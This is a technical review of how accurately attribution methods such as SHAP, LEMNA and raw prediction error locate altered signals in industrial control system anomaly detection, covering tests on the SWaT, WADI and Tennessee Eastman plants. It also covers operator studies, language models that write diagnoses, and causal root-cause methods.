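The most detailed test is in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), where ICS stands for industrial control system. It covers 156 alterations in two real test plants and one simulated plant. The real plants, both in Singapore, are SWaT, which treats water in six stages, and WADI, which distributes water. Their operators overwrote one or more signals for a fixed time and recorded which signals they changed and when. The simulated plant is the revised Tennessee Eastman simulator. Fung and colleagues replaced one of its signals in each 40-hour run with a value 2 standard deviations below the signal's normal mean, or 2, 3 or 5 above it. Of the 100 simulations they ran, 11 shut the plant down and produced no usable data.

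| Plant | Altered sensors | Altered actuators | Size of the change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 24 | 19 | 0.06–36 |
| WADI | 16 | 8 | 0.5–91 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 56 | 33 | 2–5 |

Only sensors whose readings affect the process were altered in the simulator. The tests therefore omit the easiest case for attribution, a faulty instrument that only feeds a display.

### The detectors and the version of SHAP

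Three of the five detectors are neural networks. They are a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM. Each predicts the next value of every signal from the last 50 samples. The detection index is the average squared prediction error, and the alarm limit is the level that only 0.05% of normal validation samples exceed. The other two detectors treat each signal separately. AR predicts a signal from its last ten values with a linear formula, and PASAD measures how far a signal's recent values depart from its normal pattern.

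The simplest way to rank the signals is by raw error, (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², much as in a contribution plot. Fung and colleagues compared this with eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT. They first screened the methods on artificial inputs. They took a window of normal data, shifted one signal by two standard deviations and compared the network's new prediction with its old one, so the shift was the only source of error. Three methods did best:

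- SHAP
- the saliency map, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the detection index
- LEMNA, a more flexible relative of LIME that fits a mixture of linear models.

With the convolutional network on SWaT, SHAP and the saliency map both ranked the shifted signal 2.6th on average, compared with 3.8th for LEMNA and 16.4th for raw error. Integrated gradients did worse than the saliency map. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because a single baseline cannot represent a plant's normal behaviour.

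The screening puts raw error at a disadvantage because it changes a signal's history but not the current reading that the detector compares with its prediction. The shifted signal therefore need not have a large error itself. A real attack changes both the history and the current reading, so the screening mainly tests consistency, and the recorded attacks are needed to test correctness.

SHAP also had to be adapted, because the software explains a single number and these networks predict every signal at once. Following earlier studies, Fung and colleagues picked the signal with the largest error and computed SHAP scores for the prediction of that signal alone. For example, if someone falsifies a tank's level reading and the largest error is in the flow leaving the tank, SHAP divides the *predicted flow* among the past readings. It correctly ranks the level first if the network predicts the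 flow mainly from the level, but wrongly ranks the flow first if the network relies mainly on earlier flow readings.

These scores explain the prediction rather than the alarm. Idé and Abe's theorem applies to them, so they would be the same even if the measured flow had matched the prediction exactly. The saliency map does not have this limitation because it uses the whole detection index. The SHAP results from this test therefore apply only to one adaptation of the method, and SHAP might do better or worse on the full index.

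### Accuracy at the moment of the alarm

Fung and colleagues first ranked the signals at the moment of the first alarm, as an operator would. The table shows how often the altered signal came first (top-1 accuracy), in the top five and in the top ten when signals were ranked by raw error. Average rank is the altered signal's mean position divided by the number of signals, so lower is better and a random order would give about 0.5.

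| Detector | Alterations detected | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

With the neural detectors, the signal with the largest raw error was the altered one in 24% to 39% of the detected cases. A random guess among SWaT's 51 signals would be right about 2% of the time, but an operator who relied on the top-ranked signal would still usually look in the wrong place. Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier reported a better result, using the few largest errors to trace eight of ten SWaT attacks to the right place, but Fung and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not evaluate the rest of the 32 attacks.

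AR and PASAD detected more alterations, with a more lenient alarm limit, but were worse at locating them. They treat each signal separately, so when a pump is running only because a level reading is low, the pump looks as abnormal as the level.

SHAP did slightly worse than raw error. Its average rank was 0.224 with the convolutional network, 0.193 with the GRU and 0.214 with the LSTM. In a plant with 50 signals, SHAP would rank the altered signal about two places lower than raw error does. The saliency map (0.22 to 0.26) and LEMNA (0.24 to 0.25) did even worse. At the alarm, none of these three methods, which had done best in the screening, improved on sorting the errors the detector had already computed.

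### Alarms that come too early or too late

The timing of the alarm explains much of this result. A network that predicts the sample at step t reads the 50 samples before it. If the alteration begins at step 0, then

altered share of the window = min(t, 50) / 50

If the alarm sounds immediately, at t = 0, the window contains no altered readings. SHAP scores only the readings in the window, so it cannot identify the alteration. At t = 10, four fifths of the window is still normal data. At t = 50, the window begins when the alteration does, so every reading of the altered signal is false. At t = 150, the window begins 100 steps after the alteration began. The signal is still false throughout, but controllers have reacted and the disturbance has spread to other signals.

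In one SWaT attack, an operator raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which made the plant shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's prediction error was too small to trigger the alarm. The GRU detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, after the errors of other signals had grown, and by then many of those signals looked abnormal.

The next table pools the alarm counts of the three neural detectors and gives the range of their average ranks.

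| Alarm, in steps after the start | Number of alarms | Raw error | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 146 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.21–0.28 |
| 50–99 | 31 | 0.10–0.23 | **0.07–0.11** |
| 100 or later | 125 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.18–0.22 |

SHAP did well when the alarm came between 50 and 99 steps after the attack began, but only about one alarm in ten fell in that interval. Raw error did best on late alarms. Its poor results on early alarms are harder to explain, because the current reading is already false at that point. Some early alarms may have come from the after-effects of the previous attack, since the operators ran the attacks one after another and Fung and colleagues counted any alarm during an attack as a detection.

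The groups in this table contain different alterations, so some of the difference could come from the cases themselves. Fung and colleagues therefore also kept the cases the same and moved the window so that it always began with the alteration:

| Detector | Raw error, at alarm → moved | SHAP, at alarm → moved | LEMNA, at alarm → moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.187 → 0.164 | 0.224 → 0.167 | 0.246 → 0.112 |
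| GRU | 0.141 → 0.146 | 0.193 → 0.139 | 0.242 → 0.083 |
| LSTM | 0.171 → 0.177 | 0.214 → 0.171 | 0.236 → 0.107 |

All three attribution methods improved, including the saliency map, which is not in the table. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution beats raw error when the window starts at the right moment. This is clearly true of LEMNA, whose average rank fell by more than half, but SHAP improved only enough to match raw error.

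Moving the window relies on the experimenters' log, which a real plant does not have. An alarm shows when the detection index crossed its limit, but the alteration may have begun one second or several minutes earlier. Looking back for the first unusual error may not help either, as the AIT504 case shows. Fung and colleagues suggest using attribution after an incident, when engineers can try different windows on archived data.

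They found some support for this in alterations that the detectors had missed. When the window was placed at the start of the alteration, SHAP's average rank for these was 0.17 to 0.20, not much worse than for detected alterations, while raw error's was 0.33 to 0.38. SHAP may therefore help where raw error does not if engineers learn of a problem in some other way and know roughly when it began.

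### Sensors, continuous actuators and on/off actuators

Accuracy also depended strongly on the type of signal. These are the ranges of average rank over the three neural detectors, again with the window starting at the alteration:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.15–0.16 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.33–0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.15–0.18 | **0.04–0.06** | 0.28–0.33 |
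| LEMNA | **0.08–0.09** | **0.03** | 0.25–0.29 |

For a valve that can take any position, SHAP ranked the altered signal second or third out of 50 on average, while raw error ranked it 15th or lower. Fung and colleagues suggest that attribution methods capture the relations between sensors and actuators. The adaptation of SHAP may even help. If someone forces a valve open, the largest error may well be in the flow through it. SHAP then gives the valve a high score if the network has learned to predict the flow from the valve's position.

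Every method did badly on pumps and valves that are only on or off. Fung and colleagues think this is probably because the methods treat the two states as points on a continuous scale. Attribution is also harder when the false state is the usual one. A pump that runs 90% of the time has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Forcing it off puts its signal 3 standard deviations from the mean, but keeping it on when it should stop puts the signal only 0.33 standard deviations away. The signal then hardly looks unusual, even if a tank overflows as a result.

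The comparison confounds actuator type with plant type, because most of the continuous actuators are in the simulated chemical plant and all of the on/off ones are in the water plants. Some of the gap between 0.05 and 0.30 may therefore reflect the difference between a clean simulation and real equipment.

Larger changes were easier to locate. The correlation between the logarithm of a change's size and the altered signal's average rank was −0.50 to −0.60 for SHAP and −0.34 to −0.45 for raw error with the neural detectors. This limits the practical benefit, because operators can often see very large changes on an ordinary trend chart.

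### Combining rankings

Since raw error and attribution methods succeed on different signals, Fung and colleagues combined them. They put three scores on a common scale and added them with different weights:

sensor: s = s_raw + s_saliency + s_LEMNA

actuator: s = s_raw + β × s_saliency + β × s_LEMNA

A β above 1 gives the attribution methods more weight for actuators, where raw error is weak. The best β was between 1.5 and 3.25 in all three plants, both at the alarm and with the moved window. The combined ranking beat each of its three parts at most time steps. When the start of the alteration was unknown, β = 2.5 and scores computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm gave the best results.

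The combination does not include SHAP, so its result is not evidence for adding SHAP to raw error. Fung and colleagues chose β using the same alterations they tested it on, so the gain on new faults might be smaller. However, the best β was similar in three different plants, so the whole gain is unlikely to come from this tuning. In a small survey for the same paper, operators rated rankings of about this accuracy as moderately useful if they listed 20 signals.

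### Later tests on the water data

Other researchers have since tested attribution methods on SWaT and WADI, but their scores are not always comparable. Suppose two methods each rank the signals for four faults in a plant with 50 signals. Method A ranks the altered signal 1st, 1st, 1st and 40th, while Method B ranks it 5th every time. Method A scores higher if the measure is how often the altered signal ranks first, but Method B has the better average rank, 5 against 10.75.

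| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.10 | B |
| Top-1 accuracy | 75% | 0% | A |
| Share found in the top three | 75% | 0% | A |
| Mean reciprocal rank (average of 1/position) | 0.76 | 0.20 | A |

Average rank is sensitive to a few very bad failures, whereas the other three measures depend mostly on high rankings. An operator who checks only the top-ranked variable would prefer Method A, and one who always checks the top five would prefer Method B.

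Studies can also differ on what correct answers a dataset provides. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* lists SWaT as having no labels for individual variables, so it uses SWaT only to test detection and tests its rankings on data from computer servers. Other studies identify the altered signals from the attack descriptions. Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in SWaT, while two later papers count 41.

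The closest replication is by Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*. They trained an LSTM detector with the same settings and also used average rank. But they computed the scores at each of the 50 steps after the alarm and averaged them, rather than ranking the signals once at the alarm. Their study is therefore a direct test of the usual procedure.

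| Data | SHAP: average rank | Top 1 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, all detected attacks | 0.29 | 6% | 21% |
| WADI, attacks on a single signal | 0.15 | 71% | 72% |

On SWaT, averaging SHAP scores and naming the top variable gave the wrong signal about 94% of the time. On WADI, the same procedure was right 71% of the time, but that figure comes from only nine attacks on a single signal. The altered signal was in the top ten for 75% of them. The average rank was 0.15 of the list's length, so the remaining quarter must have ranked in the lower half on average. SHAP therefore placed the altered signal either near the top of the list or far down it. The different mix of signals may explain part of the gap between the plants. In the data of Fung and colleagues, 19 of SWaT's 43 alterations were to actuators, compared with 8 of WADI's 24.

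Avdalović and colleagues also proposed their own method, which fits a local model with a term for every pair of signals. When several SWaT signals were altered at once, the method's top-ranked signal was correct in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP. But the detector had caught only eight such attacks, and over all SWaT attacks the new method's average rank was worse than SHAP's, 0.34 against 0.29. The researchers did not include raw error in the comparison, so the study does not show whether SHAP's averaged scores were any better than raw error.

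Some papers report much higher figures. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports an attribution accuracy of 94.3% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837 for its causal model, compared with an accuracy of 67.8% for the best existing method. The 67.8% figure is hard to reconcile with SHAP's 6% on SWaT, so the studies probably counted different cases or defined a correct answer differently. Evangelatos and colleagues report that their method's top-ranked variable on SWaT was always correct once they included enough of the plant's signals. They compared it only with GNNExplainer, which explains graph neural networks, so the result does not show how much better it is than SHAP or raw error.

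In *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*, Oswal, Shinde and Murli (2025) applied Kernel SHAP to an autoencoder trained on SWaT and relied on plots of the leading signals for each detected attack. They report that specialists found such explanations helpful, which suggests the explanations are plausible but does not show that they are correct.

Mishra and colleagues applied Kernel SHAP to the detector's whole anomaly score, and it still did no better than chance. This suggests that SHAP's weakness on SWaT does not come from explaining only the signal with the largest error. Better detectors did not make the ranking usable either. With four other detectors, SHAP's three top-ranked signals included between 4% and 10% of the altered signals, although all five detectors detected attacks well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.93 to 0.98.

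Another Shapley method did much better on the same five detectors, with 33% to 48% of the altered signals in its top three. *ShaTS* (2025) introduced this method, which treats all of a sensor's readings in a window as one player. Kernel SHAP treats every reading at every time step as a separate player, which makes 2,550 players for 51 signals and 50 steps. In the tests for *ShaTS*, the SHAP software's automatic setting drew 3,428 sets for 690 inputs, or about five sets per input. With so few sets, the scores are likely to be very noisy, and adding them up for each sensor does not remove all the noise. Much of Kernel SHAP's failure on SWaT may therefore come from how it estimates the scores, not from Shapley values themselves.

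The best method in the study by Mishra and colleagues compares each reading with similar normal states, but it was unreliable from one attack to the next. Its three top-ranked signals included every altered signal in 17 of 36 attacks and none in 14. The share of altered signals in its top three fell from 59% with windows of 5 steps to 29% with windows of 500. This fits the timing results of Fung and colleagues, since a longer window holds more normal data from before the attack, more of the attack's side effects, or both.

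## What operators do with a wrong or uncertain ranking

Mishra and colleagues' best method found every altered signal in some attacks and none in others, and an operator cannot tell from the ranking which has happened. The consequences of a wrong ranking therefore depend on what the operator does next.

### A cooling fault in the control room

Take Fault 4 of the Tennessee Eastman process again, after the controller has opened the valve from 41.1% to 44.9% to make up for cooling water that is 5 °C too warm. Only the valve command still looks unusual, so the display names the reactor's cooling-water valve as the root cause. The next hour might go like this, if each check takes 20 minutes:

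1. The operator sends a field operator to test the valve, which follows its command perfectly.
2. The operator moves down the list to the reactor temperature and the outlet temperature of the cooling water. A technician checks both thermometers and finds nothing wrong.
3. An hour after the alarm, the operator has cleared three sound parts. The unrecorded inlet temperature is not on the list.

Alternatively, a field operator at the valve might read a gauge on the supply pipe and notice the warm water. The same wrong ranking would then lead to the cause in 20 minutes, because the operator would be treating the top variable as a place to look rather than as a broken part.

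A rough calculation shows when following a ranking saves time. Let c be the time for the first check, T the time an ordinary diagnosis takes, and p the chance that the top variable is right. If a failed check teaches the operator nothing, then

expected time with the ranking = c + (1 − p) × T

Checking the top-ranked variable first saves time on average only if the probability that it is right is greater than the time the check takes divided by the time a full diagnosis takes. With a 20-minute check and a one-hour diagnosis, the top variable has to be right more than a third of the time. In the tests on altered signals, ranking by raw error was right in 24% to 39% of detected cases, so it could save or waste time.

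A wrong ranking can also lead the operator to make the fault worse, which is more serious than losing time. Suppose the operator believes that the valve has opened too far, switches its controller to manual and returns it to 41.1%. By the heat balance given earlier, the reactor would then have to be 5 °C hotter, at 125.4 °C, to lose as much heat as before. The actual rise would be larger, because a hotter reactor produces heat faster and the controller can no longer respond. Meanwhile, the valve command's attribution score drops to zero because the command is back at its baseline, so for a short time the operator appears to have fixed the problem.

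### What seven practitioners said they wanted

Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful a ranking would be during an attack. Participants saw sample output for the SWaT water plant, with signals, readings and attribution scores. The researchers then varied the length of the list and the miss rate, the share of attacks in which the altered signal would not be on the list. Participants rated each combination from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table gives the average ratings, with the miss rates in brackets.

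| Signals shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

A list of two signals that omits the altered one 70% of the time received the lowest rating. A display that shows only one root cause is even shorter. A list of all 34 signals always includes the altered one, but it scored only 2.43 because it hardly narrows the search.

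Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would prefer lists of 10 to 20 signals. The ratings support this less clearly than they seem to, because the longer lists usually had lower miss rates too. At a 10% miss rate, lists of five signals scored 4.14 and lists of twenty scored 3.14. At 5%, lists of twenty scored 4.43 and lists of ten scored 4.29, but with only seven participants, one person changing a rating by one point could account for that difference. Participants may also have judged each miss rate against the other two for the same list length, which would make ratings for different list lengths hard to compare.

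The gap between 1.29 and 4.43 is too large to come from one person's opinion, so these seven people clearly did not want short, unreliable lists. However, most of them worked in security, engineering or consulting, and the only one who supervised operators did so for unmanned vehicles. They were also rating hypothetical output whose miss rate they knew. An operator does not know the miss rate during a real fault, so the survey cannot show how often people would follow a wrong ranking.

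Three participants said that false alarms already cause too much work, including "wild goose chases". Two said that alerts lack the context needed to trace a cause, which a ranking might supply. Others would use a ranking to choose follow-up tests. One participant wanted at most ten sensors with few errors, and added that the right balance depends on how much testing it takes to find the cause.

### Experiments with operators

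No published trial appears to have given plant operators both correct and incorrect SHAP or DeepLIFT rankings and measured how often the incorrect ones misled them. The closest studies either show operators explanations without testing incorrect ones, or test incorrect advice that is not a ranking.

Operators like rankings. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed a dashboard to five operators of a German coal-fired power plant. The dashboard detected anomalies with an autoencoder and used a ring-shaped chart to show each signal's share of the reconstruction error, summed over the anomaly. The operators rated this chart highest of all the explanations because it would help them decide where to send the field operator. They also valued a plot of each signal against its expected course. But both displays use the same reconstruction, so if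 smearing makes a sound sensor look faulty in the chart, the plot will seem to confirm it. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes each and recorded the operators' opinions of the dashboard rather than how well they diagnosed faults with it.

Some operators read a ranking as a list of causes. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper pulp production. It forecast copper recovery or pulp quality and showed how heavily the model weighted each sensor. Operators with less knowledge of AI commonly thought the important variables caused the forecast change. Pulp operators were therefore puzzled that past pulp quality was important, although it can help predict later quality without causing it. Most participants also wrongly believed that the model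 would adjust the important variables itself.

Other operators hardly used the explanations. In a companion paper, *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid the forecast and asked operators to predict it from the explanations. Only 4 of the 13 operators counted in the results relied on the explanations. The rest looked at the sensors they normally use. Some operators in the flotation plant struggled because their usual sensors were missing from the screen. Relying on familiar sensors could protect operators from a wrong ranking, but it also means that a correct one might not help them.

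Operators may trust an explanation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trust grows when the highlighted variables match those the operators consider essential, even if the model does not rely on them. For example, when cooling water is warm, an operator who expects valve trouble would be convinced by a ranking that puts the valve command first. ITEA's *Explain guidebook human centered explainable AI for process industries* adds that operators often do not separate a model's performance from the quality of its explanations. They could therefore trust a detector's rankings too much because it has raised many correct alarms.

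Experiments with diagnostic aids, which name a fault instead of ranking variables, give some idea of what operators do when the advice is wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group monitored the process more carefully and overlooked fewer unannounced faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and followed wrong ones just as often.

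In a larger experiment with a similar result, researchers trained 45 people for 3.5 hours on a simulated process. The automation was fully reliable for some participants, missed some faults for others, and misdiagnosed some faults for the rest. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. If this carries over to rankings, operators need to see wrong rankings in simulator training, because experience with unreliable alarms will not teach them to question a ranking.

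In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without AI recommendations. They recorded eye movements, smartwatch data, actions and questionnaire answers. The results suggest that the recommendations reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation, but the study did not compare correct with incorrect advice. Tests of a similar system suggest that awareness can also fall when operators depend too much on its guidance. In a separate control-room experiment, an aid that predicted critical alarms helped people reach a diagnosis sooner but did not make the diagnosis more accurate.

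Some evidence comes from research outside process plants. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Kim, found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is correct. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that SHAP explanations alone may not be very useful to people judging alerts, although they did influence how people reached their decisions. Together, these results make it plausible that a wrong SHAP ranking would mislead some operators, but they don't provide an estimate of how many.

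A direct trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give operators the same simulated faults with a correct ranking, a wrong ranking or only trend charts. They could then record what each operator checked first, how long the operator took to reach the right diagnosis and any action that made the fault worse.

### Language models that write the diagnosis

Some systems now pass a ranking to a language model, which writes a diagnosis in plain language. Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, built such a tool for the Tennessee Eastman process. A PCA detector monitors T² and selects the six variables that contribute most to it. The language model receives these variables, their deviations from normal and a description of the plant, then proposes three causes. The contribution of variable j is

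contribution = xⱼ × Σ (tᵢ / λᵢ) pⱼᵢ, summed over the principal components i

where tᵢ is the sample's value on component i, λᵢ is the normal variance of that component and pⱼᵢ is the variable's loading. T² is a quadratic function of the readings, so this is also the Shapley value of T² with the normal average as the baseline. The language model therefore works from a SHAP ranking, though one for a single sample instead of an average.

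A written diagnosis can name an unmeasured cause, which a ranking of variables cannot. For example, Fault 2 is a rise in the share of the inert gas B in stream 4. The purge valve had opened by 21%, and the purge contained more B. From these changes, and without a list of possible faults, OpenAI's o1-preview model correctly diagnosed that more B was entering the plant, probably through stream 4.

Khan and colleagues also tested the models with a list of 15 possible causes. The detector caught 11 of the 15 faults. o1-preview included an accepted cause among its three proposals for nine of those 11, and an older model, GPT-4o, did so for seven. o1-preview's first proposal was right for only five faults, and GPT-4o's for only four. GPT-4o also proposed Fault 6, the loss of the A feed, for all 11 faults, so its correct answer for Fault 6 is weak evidence that it diagnosed the fault.

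The grading was lenient for cooling faults as well. Khan and colleagues treated warm reactor cooling water and a sticking reactor cooling-water valve as interchangeable answers, because the six variables cannot distinguish them. When the valve was sticking, GPT-4o proposed warm water but not the valve, and they counted this as correct. An operator who followed the advice would have checked the water supply instead of the valve. When the water was warm and the models had no list of causes, o1-preview wrongly suggested a blocked cooling-water valve and two problems with the D feed.

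Khan and colleagues blame many of the errors on the variables that PCA selected. For Fault 10, in which the temperature of the C feed varies, the six variables included the A feed flow, which had risen by 44%, and three signals from the stripper. o1-preview gave a coherent but wrong explanation that attributed all six to slower reactions. For Fault 13, in which the reactions do slow down, it attributed all six to a shortage of D. Accounting for every variable on the list is therefore not strong evidence that an explanation is right.

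Missing variables do not explain every wrong diagnosis. For Fault 10, the six variables included the stripper temperature, which Li and colleagues count as the root cause, but the language model still misdiagnosed the fault. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones reason much better, but they cannot recover information that the six variables do not contain.

The seven newer models in Kim's experiment received a fault label from a conventional classifier rather than attribution scores, and were still less accurate than the classifier alone (77.4% against 83.3%). Always choosing the right source would have given 92.8% accuracy.

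| What the models received | Accuracy | Classifier was right, but the model kept a wrong answer | Classifier was wrong, and the model gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Label and an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Label, instruction and the model's own earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

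Most of the errors came from ignoring good advice rather than following bad advice. Asking the models to be more critical made them follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice. When Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong and the classifier was right, it accepted the correction 97% of the time, but it kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted no corrections. Kim recommends comparing any such combination with the specialist classifier alone as well as with the unaided language model.

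The alternative is to let the language model write the text but not choose the cause. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this on 260 simulated incidents involving a tank level and a vessel temperature. Conventional detectors classified each incident as a process change, an instrument failure, data corruption in transit or "undetermined", and were right in 90% of the incidents. Four small language models were right in only 47% to 59% when they classified the incidents from the same evidence.

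When the models only had to explain the detectors' decision, software checked that each explanation named the decided cause, used only numbers from the evidence and recommended a suitable next check. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. Klymenko rated 50 of these by hand and found 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. But in the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed repeated the wrong cause, as the rules required. An operator could therefore receive a clear, faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis and a next check that suits the wrong cause.

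## Adding causal structure and testing candidates on the plant

An operator with ten candidate variables still has to find out which of them disturbed the others. Attribution scores can't show this, because they describe how a model uses its inputs, not how parts of the plant affect each other. To find out, engineers can check the order in which signals changed, consult drawings of the plant, use a causal model or test the equipment.

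### Granger causality and transfer entropy

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of causation based on prediction. As *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* defines it, a series x Granger-causes a series y if the past of x improves predictions of y beyond what the past of y and other relevant variables allow. Suppose that

yₜ = 0.5 yₜ₋₁ + 0.8 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

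where x and the noise e are random from one sample to the next and have variance 1. The best prediction of y from its own past has an error variance of 0.8² + 1 = 1.64. Adding the past of x lowers it to 1. The usual measure of the link is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(1.64/1) = 0.49. In the other direction it is 0, because the past of y does not help to predict x.

Transfer entropy applies the same idea to uncertainty in general:

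T(x → y) = H(yₜ | past of y) − H(yₜ | past of y and x)

H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next value is. For linear relations with normally distributed noise, transfer entropy is half the Granger measure, or 0.25 here. Transfer entropy can also detect nonlinear relations, but it needs more data because it requires estimating whole distributions.

To diagnose a fault, an engineer tests each pair of variables for a link, draws an arrow for each link found and looks for a variable with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. This method assumes that the data include every common cause. Suppose unmeasured warm water affects temperature x after one sample and temperature y after three. Then y repeats x two samples later, so x predicts y perfectly, even though cooling the spot where x is measured would not change y.

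Another difficulty with step faults is that the step happens only once, so there is only one sequence of events to learn from, however many samples the fault period contains. Oscillations suit these tests better because every cycle repeats the sequence.

Causal methods are not always more accurate than attribution methods. Mishra and colleagues tested AERCA, a method based on Granger causality, on the SWaT water-treatment data. Its top three variables contained 29% of the altered signals, far more than Kernel SHAP's but less than the 39% found by ShaTS, which uses no causal information. RCD and CIRCA, two causal methods developed for online services, found none of the altered signals in the top three and 30% in the top ten.

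### Maps drawn from the plant diagram

An engineer can also draw the arrows without data. They run along each pipe, between streams that exchange heat, from each measurement to the valve its controller moves, and from that valve to the flow it regulates. The map can include unmeasured quantities, such as the inlet temperature of the cooling water.

The map helps separate causes from consequences. If A influences B, and B is abnormal while A is normal, the fault is probably in B or in the link between them. If both have changed in the usual proportion, the change in B is probably a consequence of the change in A. This works only if the map matches the current plant, including any bypass or controller added since the map was drawn.

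A simple rule picks the most upstream abnormal variable as the root cause, but the result depends on the alarm limit. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, a cause at 2.9 counts as normal and its effect at 3.1 is mistaken for the root cause. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, set this rule aside because it is unclear where the limit should be.

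Feedback loops are a bigger problem. The reactor temperature changes the valve command, the command changes the water flow, and the flow changes the reactor temperature, so each is upstream of the others. The recycle stream in the Tennessee Eastman process forms a larger loop. Granger tests have the same problem and produce causal arrows in both directions.

The standard way to remove a feedback loop from a causal graph is to give each variable a separate node for each moment. The temperature at 10:00 then affects the valve at 10:01, which affects the temperature at 10:02. This works only if the samples are closer together than the steps of the loop. A flow controller can settle within seconds, while the standard Tennessee Eastman data have one sample every three minutes, so cause and effect often appear in the same sample. Researchers are still extending causal diagnosis to such systems,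 for example in *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies* (2026) and *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025).

### Scoring the noise terms instead of the readings

A structural causal model adds an equation to each node of the map:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ)

The parents of Xⱼ are the variables with arrows into it, and the noise term Nⱼ stands for everything else that affects Xⱼ. In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (2022), Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues assign Shapley values to these noise terms. A variable that is abnormal only because its parents are abnormal has an ordinary noise term, so it gets little credit.

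Take a chain A → B → C with the equations

A = N_A

B = A + N_B

C = B + N_C

All three average zero in normal operation. The standard deviation is 1 for N_A and 0.5 for the other two noise terms. A disturbance raises A to 3, and the readings are 3, 3.5 and 4. Subtracting each variable's parent gives the noise terms:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.0 | 3.5 | **4.0** |
| Reading, in its normal standard deviations | 3.00 | 3.13 | **3.27** |
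| Noise term | **3.0** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise term, in its normal standard deviations | **3** | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value for the outlier score of C | **5.59** | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The readings point to C, the variable furthest from the disturbance. If a detector added up the three readings, marginal SHAP would also rank C first. The noise terms clearly single out A.

The last row comes from an outlier score, which measures how rare the reading of C is:

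S(c) = −ln P(C ≥ c)

In normal operation C reaches 4 about once in 1,800 samples, so the score is 7.51. The method then calculates the probability that C would reach 4 if one noise term took a fresh value from normal operation and the others stayed the same. With a fresh N_A, the probability falls from 1 to 0.00135, which contributes −ln 0.00135 = 6.61. With a fresh N_B, it falls only to 0.159, which contributes 1.84. These contributions depend on which terms have already been replaced, so the method averages them over all orders, as SHAP does. The three averages add up to 7.51.

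In an example by Budhathoki and colleagues, four services behind a web shop are all slow for one customer. The method attributes 58% of the delay's outlier score to the web service itself, 40% to the database and 1% to each of the other two, which were slow because of the database.

This approach could improve the diagnosis of Fault 4, the warm cooling water. After the controller has settled, only the valve command looks unusual, at 44.9%. A causal model with separate nodes for each moment can attribute the command to the earlier rise in reactor temperature, so the command's noise term is normal. The outlet temperature of 94.6 °C looks normal, but the heat balance given earlier predicts 93.0 °C with the valve at 44.9% and inlet water at the usual 35 °C. The unexplained 1.6 °C points to the cooling water rather than the valve.

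### When noise terms mislead

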